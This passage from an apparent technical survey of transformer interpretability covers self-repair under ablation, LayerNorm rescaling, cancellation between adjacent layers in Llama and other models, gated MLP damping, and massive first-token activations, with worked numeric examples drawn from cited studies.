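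Suppose the old logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it shortens the stream by about 2 percent, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, rather than −0.5, even though the outputs of all other components are unchanged. If S/S′ is 1.06, the change is 0.60 − 0.53 = +0.07, so removing the head raises the logit despite the head's positive contribution. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases when they set the output of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M to zero. Only the final normalization could have caused them, because this model runs each layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so no other block comes after a last-layer head.

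Ablation usually does shorten the stream. Rushing and Nanda examined another last-layer head in the same model on the 2 percent of tokens where it contributed most. S was larger than S′ on all of these tokens with zero ablation, on 99 percent with mean ablation and on 91 percent with resampling. Their explanation is that components that favor the same token tend to write in similar directions, so the head's output lies partly along the stream.

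Researchers call the difference between the expected and actual loss "self-repair". In the first example, it is 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. The amount varied so much from token to token that it sometimes exceeded the head's whole contribution.

Their rough estimate is that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, averaged across many layers. Dividing by very small contributions gave extreme values, so they kept only the tokens where each head contributed most and limited every percentage to between 0 and 100. They warn that the result could partly reflect rescaling outweighing the head's contribution altogether in 30 percent of cases. They present the estimate as evidence that the effect exists and is not trivial, and suggest holding the normalization scale fixed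 during ablation to avoid the effect.

### Cancellation that looks like repair

Cancellation also produces self-repair. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one reads its output and subtracts 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Ablating a head like L0H2 would therefore make the model appear to compensate for the loss, even if no other component had taken over the head's function.

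Rushing and Nanda traced much of the self-repair in the last MLP block to a few neurons that oppose the head in normal runs and oppose it less after the ablation. In Llama 7B, the strongest of these neurons made up for at least 10 percent of one head's contribution on more than 40 percent of the tokens examined. The neurons involved vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of tokens.

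*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) traced the same release of suppression in Pythia-410M by removing ten retrieval heads, which copy content from earlier in the text, one at a time. As more were removed, the heads that normally suppress copying did so less, and after the tenth removal the suppression was almost gone. Hiding the retrieval heads' output from only the suppressing heads also raised the suppressing heads' contribution. This resembles the patching result for L0H2 and again suggests that the suppressing heads subtract what they read.

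Researchers dispute how much self-repair is released cancellation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of it is. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that account for more than half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to their value for the opposite statement, and measured how later parts of the model responded. Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these moved against the signal. A backup that switches on only when the signal fails should instead stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition is already there in the normal run and that ablation only releases it.

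Ahmad and colleagues selected these 81 components because their output weights favor or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion that opposes the signal may differ elsewhere. The measured effects on the verdict do not show how much of a particular vector is missing from the stream. In the three components they checked, rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping one normal value for another need not shorten the stream vector as deleting a component does. Ahmad and colleagues still recommend holding the normalization scale fixed when deleting components.

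In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran that control on deletions in GPT-2 Small. After a text such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help to write "Mary". Removing all three only lowers the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held every normalization scale at its original value, the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. So rescaling does not create these backups, though it does make unrelated heads look more important.

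Gong and colleagues describe the eight heads as dormant parts that take over after a failure. On the same task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test respond linearly and in opposition to the signal. They interpret the backup as the release of opposition that already existed. If they are right, GPT-2 Small holds these heads back in every normal run, and partial cancellation is common in the model. Both groups agree that normalization plays a minor part.

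### Attribution in GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to run without LayerNorm, which makes it possible to check directly how far rescaling distorts attribution. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the direct logit attribution, computed with the stored scale, to the direct effect. To find the direct effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, normalized the result again and measured the change in the logit. In the example above, with an old logit of 10, the attribution is 0.5 and the direct effect is 0.31.

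Over 1,000 texts, the average difference between the two was 49 percent of the average direct effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent. It was 58 percent in a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. In the version without LayerNorm it was necessarily zero, because dividing by a constant makes the logits a weighted sum of what the components wrote.

Removing LayerNorm makes a component's direct effect exact by eliminating the error from rescaling, but the direct effect still leaves out how later blocks respond to that component. A head like L0H2, whose output later heads cancel, would therefore still get full credit.

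Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal value, which avoids running the model again for each value. Many researchers suspected that LayerNorm caused most of the approximation's errors, but on 480 prompts similar to the one about Mary and John, the approximation was no better without LayerNorm. The errors probably come from the other nonlinear parts of the model, such as the attention weights and the MLP neurons.

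Longer training did not close the small gap in loss between these models and the copies that kept LayerNorm. On a broader collection of texts called The Pile, the loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm averaged 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, because the model was extremely overconfident on very few texts. Its median loss was close to the original's. In a later version of the paper, more cautiously titled *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues claim only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models. They also advise caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the originals, since their internal workings are similar but not identical.

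## Adjacent layers that reverse each other in Llama and other models

Large models also partly remove what earlier layers wrote, as the small model GELU-4L does with one head's output. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, which first appeared in 2025, Patrawala, Feng, Jones and Steinhardt reported that in several families of large models, each layer's update points partly against the previous layer's update at almost every token. This cancels about a fifth of what the earlier layer wrote. Researchers disagree about whether the later layer selects what it removes or opposes almost anything new.

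### Opposed updates in five model families

Patrawala and colleagues ran about 100,000 tokens from the WikiText collection through models from seven families. At each token they computed the cosine similarity between the updates of every pair of layers, then averaged over tokens. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, the updates of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. The negative similarity was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Updates from layers further apart were on average at right angles or slightly aligned. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this negative similarity between adjacent layers.

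Suppose the first layer's update is (10, 0) and the second layer's is (−2, 9.8). Both have a length of about 10, and their cosine similarity is −0.2. Their sum is (8, 9.8), so the second layer has removed a fifth of the first update. If the second update were half as long in the same direction, it would remove only a tenth. Most of the second update is at right angles to the first, so the second layer mainly adds new content.

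In the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A value of −0.2 is therefore more than twelve standard deviations below the average, and even −0.1 is more than six below.

Real updates vary along fewer dimensions than random vectors do. In the layers with the strongest effect, 500 to 800 dimensions account for 80 percent of the variance. Patrawala and colleagues therefore also compared each layer's update at one token with the next layer's update at a different token. These similarities averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean and −0.2 is about six. The researchers count a pair of layers as cancelling at a token if the similarity between the two updates is below −0.1.

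By that count, the number of cancelling pairs in Llama 3.1 8B varied from token to token. A line break had 12.4 on average, while the word "sustainability" had 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation had high counts, and the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers cancel each other more when a token's meaning depends on its context.

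### Training, MLP blocks and normalization

The opposition between adjacent layers is learned during training. In OLMo 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition 5 percent of the way through. It had appeared in the middle layers by 21 percent, after about half a trillion tokens, and then grew stronger and spread. The same pattern developed in two OLMo 2 models. The test text was only about 500 tokens long, though Patrawala and colleagues report that the choice of text made little difference.

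MLP blocks seem to do most of the cancelling. Their updates oppose those of the preceding MLP block and the preceding attention blocks. Attention updates also oppose those of earlier MLP blocks, but tend to align with one another.

Normalization might explain some of this cancellation. It removes the stream's length from a block's input, so a block might write a larger update than needed to ensure that it has an effect, and the next layer might then trim the excess. Patrawala and colleagues judged that this could not be the whole cause. Gemma 2 normalizes each block's output as well as its input, which should make the stream's length more predictable, yet its layers cancel each other even more than those of the first Gemma. OLMo 2 normalizes the outputs instead of the inputs, so its blocks receive the stream with its length intact, and its layers still cancel each other.

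The hidden length is also less of an obstacle to partial cancellation than to full deletion. If the whole stream were 10 percent longer, the second layer in the example would receive the same normalized input and write the same update, which would remove 18 percent of the first update instead of 20 percent.

### Scaling one layer's update

A negative similarity does not show that the second layer responds to the first, since both might respond to something earlier. To test whether it does, Patrawala and colleagues changed the second layer's input by adding α**a** to the stream, where **a** is the first layer's update and α ranges from −1, which removes the update, to 1, which doubles it. They then measured the similarity between **a** and the second layer's new output.

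The opposition grew almost linearly with α, so the second layer depends on what the first one wrote. The opposition began to weaken once the update was amplified to more than three times its normal size (α above 2).

Removing the update made the similarity positive, most strongly in early layers. The second layer then wrote some of the missing content. Patrawala and colleagues note that this resembles self-repair, and that removing a whole update puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

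Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) explain the positive value more simply in *Closed Gates Leak*. They split what the next layer writes along the earlier update into two parts: what it writes when that update is missing from its input, and how much less it writes when the update is present. The table gives both as fractions of the earlier update's length.

| Model | Written when the update is missing | Reduction when it is present | Net |
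|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.257 | 0.502 | −0.245 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.204 | 0.393 | −0.189 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +0.152 | 0.289 | −0.137 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.162 | 0.201 | −0.039 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | +0.156 | 0.157 | −0.001 |

In Llama 3.2 1B, the next layer would add about a quarter of the earlier layer's update even if that update were absent. When the update is present, the next layer's output in that direction falls by half of the update's length, so the layer removes about a quarter of the update overall. Deleting the update prevents this drop, and the next layer then adds the quarter. This fits the view of Ahmad and colleagues that apparent backup after a deletion occurs because opposition already active in the normal run stops.

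The reduction, which Dam and Gopalakrishnan call damping, is present in all five models, including TinyLlama, where it is not visible in the net figure. A similarity near zero between two layers therefore does not show that the second is unaffected by the first. Model families may also differ only in degree. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found weak cancellation in Phi-3-mini after excluding, as they did for the table, each layer's average update and five dimensions that are large at every token.

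### The response to a small push

To find out whether a layer removes all parts of an earlier update equally, Patrawala and colleagues examined the layer's Jacobian, a matrix J that describes how the layer's update changes when its input changes slightly. Adding a small vector δ to the stream before the layer changes the update by about Jδ.

If J multiplies vectors along some direction by a number λ, its eigenvalue, then a push of size 0.1 along that direction changes the layer's update by 0.1λ in the same direction. The original push is still in the stream, so the total change after the layer is 0.1(1 + λ).

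- With λ = −1, the total is 0, so the layer has removed the push completely.
- With λ = 0, the total is 0.1, so the layer has left it alone.
- With λ = +0.5, the total is 0.15, so the layer has strengthened it.

In a real model, changing a layer's input along one direction can also change its output along others. Patrawala and colleagues therefore used the symmetrized matrix (J + Jᵀ)/2, which keeps only the part of J that determines how much the output changes along the same direction as the input. An eigenvalue of −1 shows that the layer removes the component along a direction, but the layer may also write the same information along another direction.

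About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues in Llama 3.1 8B were negative, so the layers oppose the earlier update along most directions. For 50 cases of cancellation, Patrawala and colleagues selected the 50 eigenvectors along which the earlier update was largest. The eigenvalues of these eigenvectors formed two groups, one near −1 and one near +0.5. In 50 cases without cancellation, the eigenvalues had a single peak at 0. Patrawala and colleagues concluded that a layer fully removes some parts of the earlier update and strengthens others, rather than shrinking the whole update uniformly.

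This covers only the 50 directions, which hold a little over 15 percent of each update's variance. The Jacobian is also accurate only for changes much smaller than the full earlier update. Its error was about 5 percent for changes up to a tenth of that update's size.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated the analysis on the same model and text, and added a comparison with the update that the same layer wrote at a different token. For the token's own update, 37 percent of the eigenvalues were below −0.75 and 29 percent were above +0.25, compared with 41 and 16 percent for the other token's update. Most of the two-group pattern therefore appears even for an update unrelated to the current token, so the pattern is weak evidence that the layer selects by content, although the difference in the upper group is unexplained.

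### The "propose and reject" hypothesis

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context from its attention block, removes the irrelevant ones. In the number "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202", and the next layer might remove the two that don't fit. They say they did not test this hypothesis.

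If it were right, the next layer should oppose a token's own update much more than an unrelated vector. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by taking the earlier update out of the next layer's input, putting another vector of the same length in its place, and running the layer again. In the six models with clear cancellation, they divided the effect into three parts:

- 55 to 70 percent would remain if the layer damped the update only as much as a random vector.
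- A further 26 to 41 percent came from extra damping of the directions in which the earlier layer usually writes, whatever the current token.
- Between −2 and 12 percent was specific to the token's own update.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan also sorted the contributions of neurons within the earlier update by whether they raised the model's prediction error (harmful) or lowered it (helpful). A layer that filters out errors should remove more of the harmful contributions. In seven models, the next MLP block damped harmful contributions at 0.98 to 1.02 times the rate of helpful ones. To check that the test could detect selection, they added an artificial mechanism that removed a quarter of the strongest harmful contributions, and the test detected it in every model.

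The results are less clear in models with weak cancellation. In three of these, damping at the random rate would preserve only 40 to 50 percent of the effect, which met a criterion Dam and Gopalakrishnan had set in advance for rejecting their claim. They attribute this to arithmetic, since the net effect in these models is a small difference between two larger quantities. A separate test on three models also found slight selection, with the next MLP block damping directions for unsuitable next words 4 to 14 percent more than directions for suitable ones.

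The evidence is thus against "propose and reject" as the main cause in the models with clear cancellation. The cause affects what kind of erasing takes place. A layer that removes "hundred" and keeps "million" deletes a feature, whereas a layer that shrinks both by a fifth leaves them as easy to tell apart as before. Uniform shrinking is literally cancellation, because the later layer writes part of the negative of what the earlier layer wrote, but its effect on the features is closer to dilution.

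Patrawala and colleagues also found it puzzling that the next layer does the reversing, since then only one layer can use the removed content. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that MLP blocks damp an update from two layers back at 90 to 95 percent of the rate for the previous layer. But by then the layer in between has usually removed part of that update, and attention blocks write more along the update's direction, so the net effect is close to zero.

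### How closed gates produce the opposition

Most of the damping comes from a detail of the MLP blocks in these models. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, u and g, and a set of output weights, d. For a normalized input z, it writes

SiLU(g·z) × (u·z) × d, where SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The first factor is the gate, which is closed when g·z is zero or negative. A neuron with a closed gate can still write something, because SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28. If g·z is −1 and u·z is 2, the neuron writes −0.27 × 2 = −0.54 times d. If d points roughly the same way as u, the neuron subtracts a little of what it reads. If g·z were +1, it would add 1.46 times d instead.

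At a typical token, between 62 and 83 percent of the gates are closed. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that closed neurons with aligned input and output weights account for 71 to 140 percent of the damping in ten models. The figure can exceed 100 percent because other neurons offset some of the damping. Neurons that appear from their weights to strengthen a feature therefore weaken it slightly whenever their gates are closed.

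Setting the negative values to zero in one MLP block at a time changed the similarity between adjacent updates from −0.222 to +0.032 in Llama 3.2 1B. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also phased out the negative values while training Qwen2.5 0.5B on a further 249 million tokens. The similarity rose from −0.184 to +0.021, while in a copy trained normally it was −0.170. The changed model predicted text somewhat worse, but two other altered copies with the same loss still showed cancellation, so worse prediction alone does not explain the rise in similarity.

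Gates are not the only source of opposition. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained four small models from scratch without the negative values, one still showed cancellation. In GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gates, the damping comes from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained ungated models with up to 405 million parameters and found that their MLP blocks also oppose their input along most directions. In the middle layers of the largest model, negative eigenvalues accounted for more than nine tenths of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

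None of this shows whether the cancellation is useful. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan restored what an MLP block had removed, the loss rose by 0.002 to 0.026, or 1.3 to 3.5 times the increase from an equally large change along an unrelated update. The removed content may have been wrong, or later layers may have adapted to its absence during training.

### Updates that oppose the whole stream

The studies so far compare one update with the next. Csordás, Manning and Potts (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025) instead compared each update with the entire stream it joins, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems. They take a negative cosine similarity to mean that the layer erases features, a positive one to mean that it strengthens them, and a value near zero to mean that it writes something new.

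The first layer's update was nearly perpendicular to the residual stream, and the next few layers' updates mostly aligned with it. Through the rest of the first half, updates mostly pointed against the stream. Near the middle, they abruptly switched direction, and the remaining layers reinforced what was already present.

The size of the updates changed at about the same depth. Relative to the length of the stream, they stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply in the middle, especially in the attention blocks, and grew again only in the last few layers. The stream kept growing throughout, but an update can erase part of the stream and still lengthen it. For example, an update 30 percent as long as the stream, with a cosine similarity of −0.1 to it, removes 3 percent of the stream along the stream's original direction but makes it about 1.5 percent longer overall.

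Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same change of sign in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The change came 56 to 75 percent of the way through the layers in 35 of 36 combinations of model and test. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also reports that late updates shrink and increasingly align with the stream, but describes middle-layer updates as nearly at right angles to it.

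Csordás and colleagues state two limits of the measure. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so a layer whose output opposes the stream may not be removing any one feature. Cosine similarity also misses new features when the layer erases or strengthens existing ones at the same time. If the stream is 5p and a layer adds −p + 3q, with p and q perpendicular, the similarity is −0.32. The value is negative because the layer removes a fifth of the stream's component along p, but it doesn't show that the layer also writes three times that amount along q.

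The measure also doesn't show which part of the stream a layer opposes. Suppose the previous update is 30 percent as long as the stream and at right angles to the rest of it. A layer that opposes only this update, with a similarity of −0.2 to it, has a similarity of −0.06 to the whole stream. Some of the apparent erasing in the first half could therefore be the opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found, which would leave older content untouched.

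### Replacing a token's state with an average

Csordás and colleagues also tested how long the model keeps using what it has stored at each token. They replaced the stream at one token after one layer with that layer's average stream over many tokens and problems, which contains almost nothing specific to the token. They left the other tokens' streams unchanged, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the probabilities of the answer's words changed. They repeated this for every token and layer.

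In "residual erasure", the researchers replace a token's state themselves, so the result is evidence about whether the model still uses that state, not whether the model has erased it. If replacing the state after layer 10 changes the answer but replacing it after layer 20 does not, later computation needed that state at layer 10 and no longer needs it at layer 20. The information may still be in the stream at layer 20, and another token's stream may hold a copy that the model still uses.

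All the tokens of an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing them after that had little effect, even if they were needed for later steps of the calculation. The pattern was less clear for questions that require combining two facts, but the second half of the model still made little use of earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same results, while the Qwen 3 models used earlier tokens for more of their layers.

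In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time for the first part of a text and measured how the predictions for the rest changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B barely changed the predictions for later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. But skipping such a layer at every token changed the predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore seem mainly to refine the prediction for the current token.

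These Llama models thus stop using the information stored at earlier tokens at about the depth where updates stop opposing the residual stream. From the middle layers onward, the models appear to leave much of that information in place without using it.

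## Very large first-token activations that late layers remove

In most large language models, a few entries of the residual stream at the first token become thousands of times larger than typical entries. An early block writes them, they stay almost constant through the middle layers, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by writing the opposite values. This cancellation is far more complete than that between neighbouring layers, which remove a fifth of each other's updates. Normalization does not prevent it, because the large values are nearly the same in every text.

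Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of these activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an entry massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the layer's median. In one example from Llama 2 7B, the stream had about 40,000 entries across all tokens, at most four of which were massive. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. The massive entries were always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, they occurred only at the first token.

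### An early write and a late removal

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tracks the three largest coordinates through every block of several Llama and Qwen models. It counts attention and MLP blocks separately, so the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B make 64 blocks. Attention blocks have odd numbers and MLP blocks have even numbers.

| Model | Blocks in total | Blocks that write the values | Blocks that remove them |
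|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78 and 79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70 and 72 |

In Llama 2 7B, the MLP block of layer 2 writes the very large first-token activations and the MLP block of layer 31 removes them. The blocks in between typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than these activations to the same coordinates. The late blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign, which brings the entries back to the ordinary range. This cancellation has to be precise, since reducing a value of 2,600 to 26 requires a block to write −2,574, which is within 1 percent of the exact negative.

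Heimersheim and Turner had seen the same pattern in GPT-2 XL in 2023. At the first token, where their software inserted an end-of-text marker, the norm rose much faster than elsewhere, levelled off, and fell after about layer 35. Padding tokens, which fill texts out to equal length, followed a similar curve. These large norms very probably reflect massive activations. A forum post, *the curious case of the bos token*, traces a first-token value of about 3,000 in GPT-2 Small to a single early MLP block.

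The first token can also stop standing out because the other tokens' activations grow. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) measured the norm of the whole vector in models from the Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma and Bloom families. The first token's norm went from more than 1,000 times that of other tokens to less than 10 times. The first token's own norm levelled off or fell in the last layers, but most of the change came from sharp growth in the other tokens' norms, which removes nothing from the first token. The two studies do not directly conflict, because they examined mostly different models and the norm of a whole vector can stay large after its few largest coordinates have shrunk.

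### How an MLP block writes a value in the thousands

The MLP blocks of these models have gated neurons, which write SiLU(g·z) × (u·z) × d for a normalized input z. When g·z is large and positive, SiLU(g·z) is almost equal to g·z, so the neuron multiplies two readings of the same input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in the neurons responsible for massive activations, the input weights g and u point almost the same way, and the output weights d have an unusually large entry at the affected coordinate. Adding up these neurons, the value that the block writes there is approximately

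λ × (s·z)²

where s is a direction of length one and λ is a fixed gain. The square makes the block very selective. In Llama 2 7B, z has a length of √4096, or 64, if we ignore the learned gains. With λ = 2, a token whose cosine similarity to s is 0.5 receives 2 × 32², or 2,048. A token with a similarity of 0.05 receives about 20.

Almost any token triggers this mechanism if it comes first. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations in the first position but rarely did so later in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so an early attention block applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text. Training can shape these matrices to turn nearly any token toward s. Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

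Normalization also helps to produce these large activations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced those in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where much of the first token's content lies in coordinates with large normalization gains. The input to the MLP block is therefore already larger at the first token than at the others.

In Llama 2 7B, the affected coordinates share nearly the same trigger direction s, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, dispute this for a Llama model with 1.28 billion parameters, where they found a typical similarity of 0.53 between the trigger directions of massive coordinates and 0.46 between those of ordinary ones. But they averaged over all layers, which could hide a shared direction in the one or two blocks that write the values. Their other results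 agree with the account above, with much larger gains for massive coordinates than for ordinary ones.

Gated neurons make it efficient to produce very large activations, but models can do so without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and varied the MLP block. The largest activation was 3,818 with gated neurons, 3,369 with ordinary neurons, 688 with a single linear layer in place of the MLP block, and 637 with attention blocks alone. The last two designs built up their values gradually over several layers.

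The late removal uses the same kind of neurons. In Llama 2 7B, only the MLP blocks that write or remove the large values have these exceptionally large gains. If a late block detects the direction those values produce and has a gain of the opposite sign, it writes the negative of the values.

### Why the middle layers leave the values in place

Sun, Chen and colleagues set these very large activations to zero in Llama 2 7B at the layer where they first appear, which changed only four numbers. Average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69 to 37 percent, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. Setting the activations to their average over 100 texts instead made almost no difference. They therefore act as a constant that later layers rely on, and a middle layer that cancelled them would do the same damage as setting them to zero.

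Mukhopadhyay and colleagues offer another reason. They found that attention and MLP blocks have unusually small input weights on the massive coordinates but normal-sized output weights there. The blocks can therefore add to these coordinates but cannot correct them, because they barely respond to the coordinates' values. During training, the small input weights in the MLP blocks were detectable after 2,300 steps, and the large gains appeared at 4,500. They note that this order does not establish that one caused the other.

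The input weights are still large enough for a block to detect these values. By their formula, the squared weights of the attention value matrices on a typical massive coordinate are about 30 to 40 percent of the average, even in the layer where they are smallest. For the MLP blocks, they are 50 to 70 percent. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also found that the massive coordinates remain larger than others after normalization. A middle block therefore receives a clear signal from them, and more likely leaves them in place because removing them would make predictions worse.

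Training models with value matrices that had to respond equally to all directions shrank the massive activations by less than a tenth. Fixing the input weights of the MLP blocks at random values that also favored no direction lowered the largest activation from about 2,270 to 681. Part of that drop may have occurred because the MLP blocks were less able to learn.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the middle layers maintain the values or only carry them along. In Llama 3 8B, they deleted what the first layer's MLP block writes at the first token and let the rest of the model run normally. The first token's norm, which normally reaches about 100 times that of other tokens, then stayed within twice theirs. The deletion also removed the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to give the first token a large share of their attention whatever the text. No later layer rebuilt the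 missing values, so in this model a single early write accounts for them. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, several layers contribute, and only deleting all of those layers' writes removed the effect.

The experiment also tests whether the removal depends on the late block's input. If the block wrote its large negative values regardless of input, the first token's norm would have jumped near the end of the altered run. If the norm stayed low through the last layer, the block writes those values only when there is a large activation to remove.

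### Changing the normalization

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter model with different normalization. The table gives each version's largest activation and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

| Normalization | Largest value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Normalization of each block's input and output | 520 | 9.8 |
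| The same, but with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |
| A bounded function applied to each entry separately | 153 | 10.0 |

Normalizing a block's output limits how much the block can write at once. Replacing normalization with a bounded function, a version of tanh, treats each entry separately, so one huge entry no longer shrinks the others. With either change, the large values mostly disappeared and the predictions were about as good. Massive activations are therefore useful to a pre-norm model that has learned to depend on them, but a model trained with another design can do without them.

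Researchers disagree about how much eliminating these outliers harms a model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that removing normalization eliminates them but makes models worse or less stable, because the outliers rescale everything else. Models kept their performance when they had another way to rescale, such as a learned gate. The disagreement may come partly from the kind of outlier studied, since that paper also covers values tied to a coordinate rather than to a particular token.

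Output normalization does not always prevent large values. *The curious case of the bos token* reports that the first-token value in Gemma 2 2B, which has output normalization, climbs gradually over all the layers. The gains applied after the normalization multiply the affected coordinate by about six at a typical layer, which partly offsets the limit the normalization imposes.

### A size that the weights can store

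Normalization hides how much of an old update a later block must cancel, but this is a problem only if the amount varies. For example, if the stream is always 3f + 4g and never 6f + 8g, a block can learn to write −3f, which will always cancel the f term.

To remove a massive activation in this way, a late block has to detect the token and write the right amount. The token is easy to detect because its few huge coordinates always stand in nearly the same proportions, and normalization shrinks everything else. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of such tokens in Llama 2 7B pointed in different directions before the early write but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. If a token has ordinary content of length 10 beside a value of 2,600, that content makes up about 0.4 percent of the normalized vector's length.

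The size of these activations is also predictable. Over 100 texts, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest value in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5 percent of the average. In Llama 2 13B the standard deviation was 1.1 percent of the average. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's norm and direction in Qwen3-4B were nearly the same across inputs and throughout the middle layers. This held even though the first token differed between texts, since Qwen3-4B does not insert a start marker.

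Subtracting a fixed amount would therefore remove about 95 percent of the value in Llama 2 7B and 99 percent in Llama 2 13B. An error of 141 is still far larger than an ordinary entry, and to reduce it the late blocks must respond to the small differences between these tokens. When every text begins with the same start marker, there are no such differences, because the first token cannot attend to anything after it and its stream is identical in every text, at every layer. Heimersheim and Turner gave this explanation for their U-shaped curves, and said that their argument about the difficulty of cancelling did not apply to first-token and padding positions.

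The size of these activations and the coordinates where they occur are specific to each trained model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved the largest value between 1,447 and 12,275. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random starting points and found no overlap between their sets of three largest coordinates. Within a model, these coordinates settled early in training and were the same for ten unrelated texts. Each model therefore has to learn what to subtract, but it can use the same subtraction for all texts.

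A pre-norm model can therefore delete an earlier update almost completely. This evidence does not extend to features whose size depends on the text, such as the plural noun feature, because a late block could not store the right amount to subtract in advance. The output of L0H2 in GELU-4L also seems to vary little with the text. The opposition between adjacent layers does affect text-dependent updates, but it is only partial.

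Deleting a constant also removes almost no information. It restores the share of the stream held by the token's ordinary content, which the massive values had diluted. This matters when the massive values occur at a period, because the model has to predict the next word there. If they were still present at the end, the final normalized vector, and so the prediction, would be almost the same after every such period.

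Gemma 7B may show predictable cancellation at ordinary tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that all its tokens start with very high norms, which they attribute to the embeddings. The first token's norm stays high while the other tokens' norms fall, which implies some cancellation. A token's embedding is the same in every text, so the weights of an early layer can store its size too.

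## Token identity that probes lose and exact prompt recovery finds

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) used linear probes in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* and reported that early layers of two Llama models erase token identity at the last token of names and long words. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never give the same internal state. The two results are compatible because a linear probe can miss information that the full state still determines.

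### Probes at the last token of a word

Llama 2 7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these means north or east, so the model has to work out the word from their combination. It can't do this before "astern", because a token's stream draws only on that token and the ones before it. Feucht and colleagues expected the stream at the last token of such a word to contain a record of the earlier tokens.

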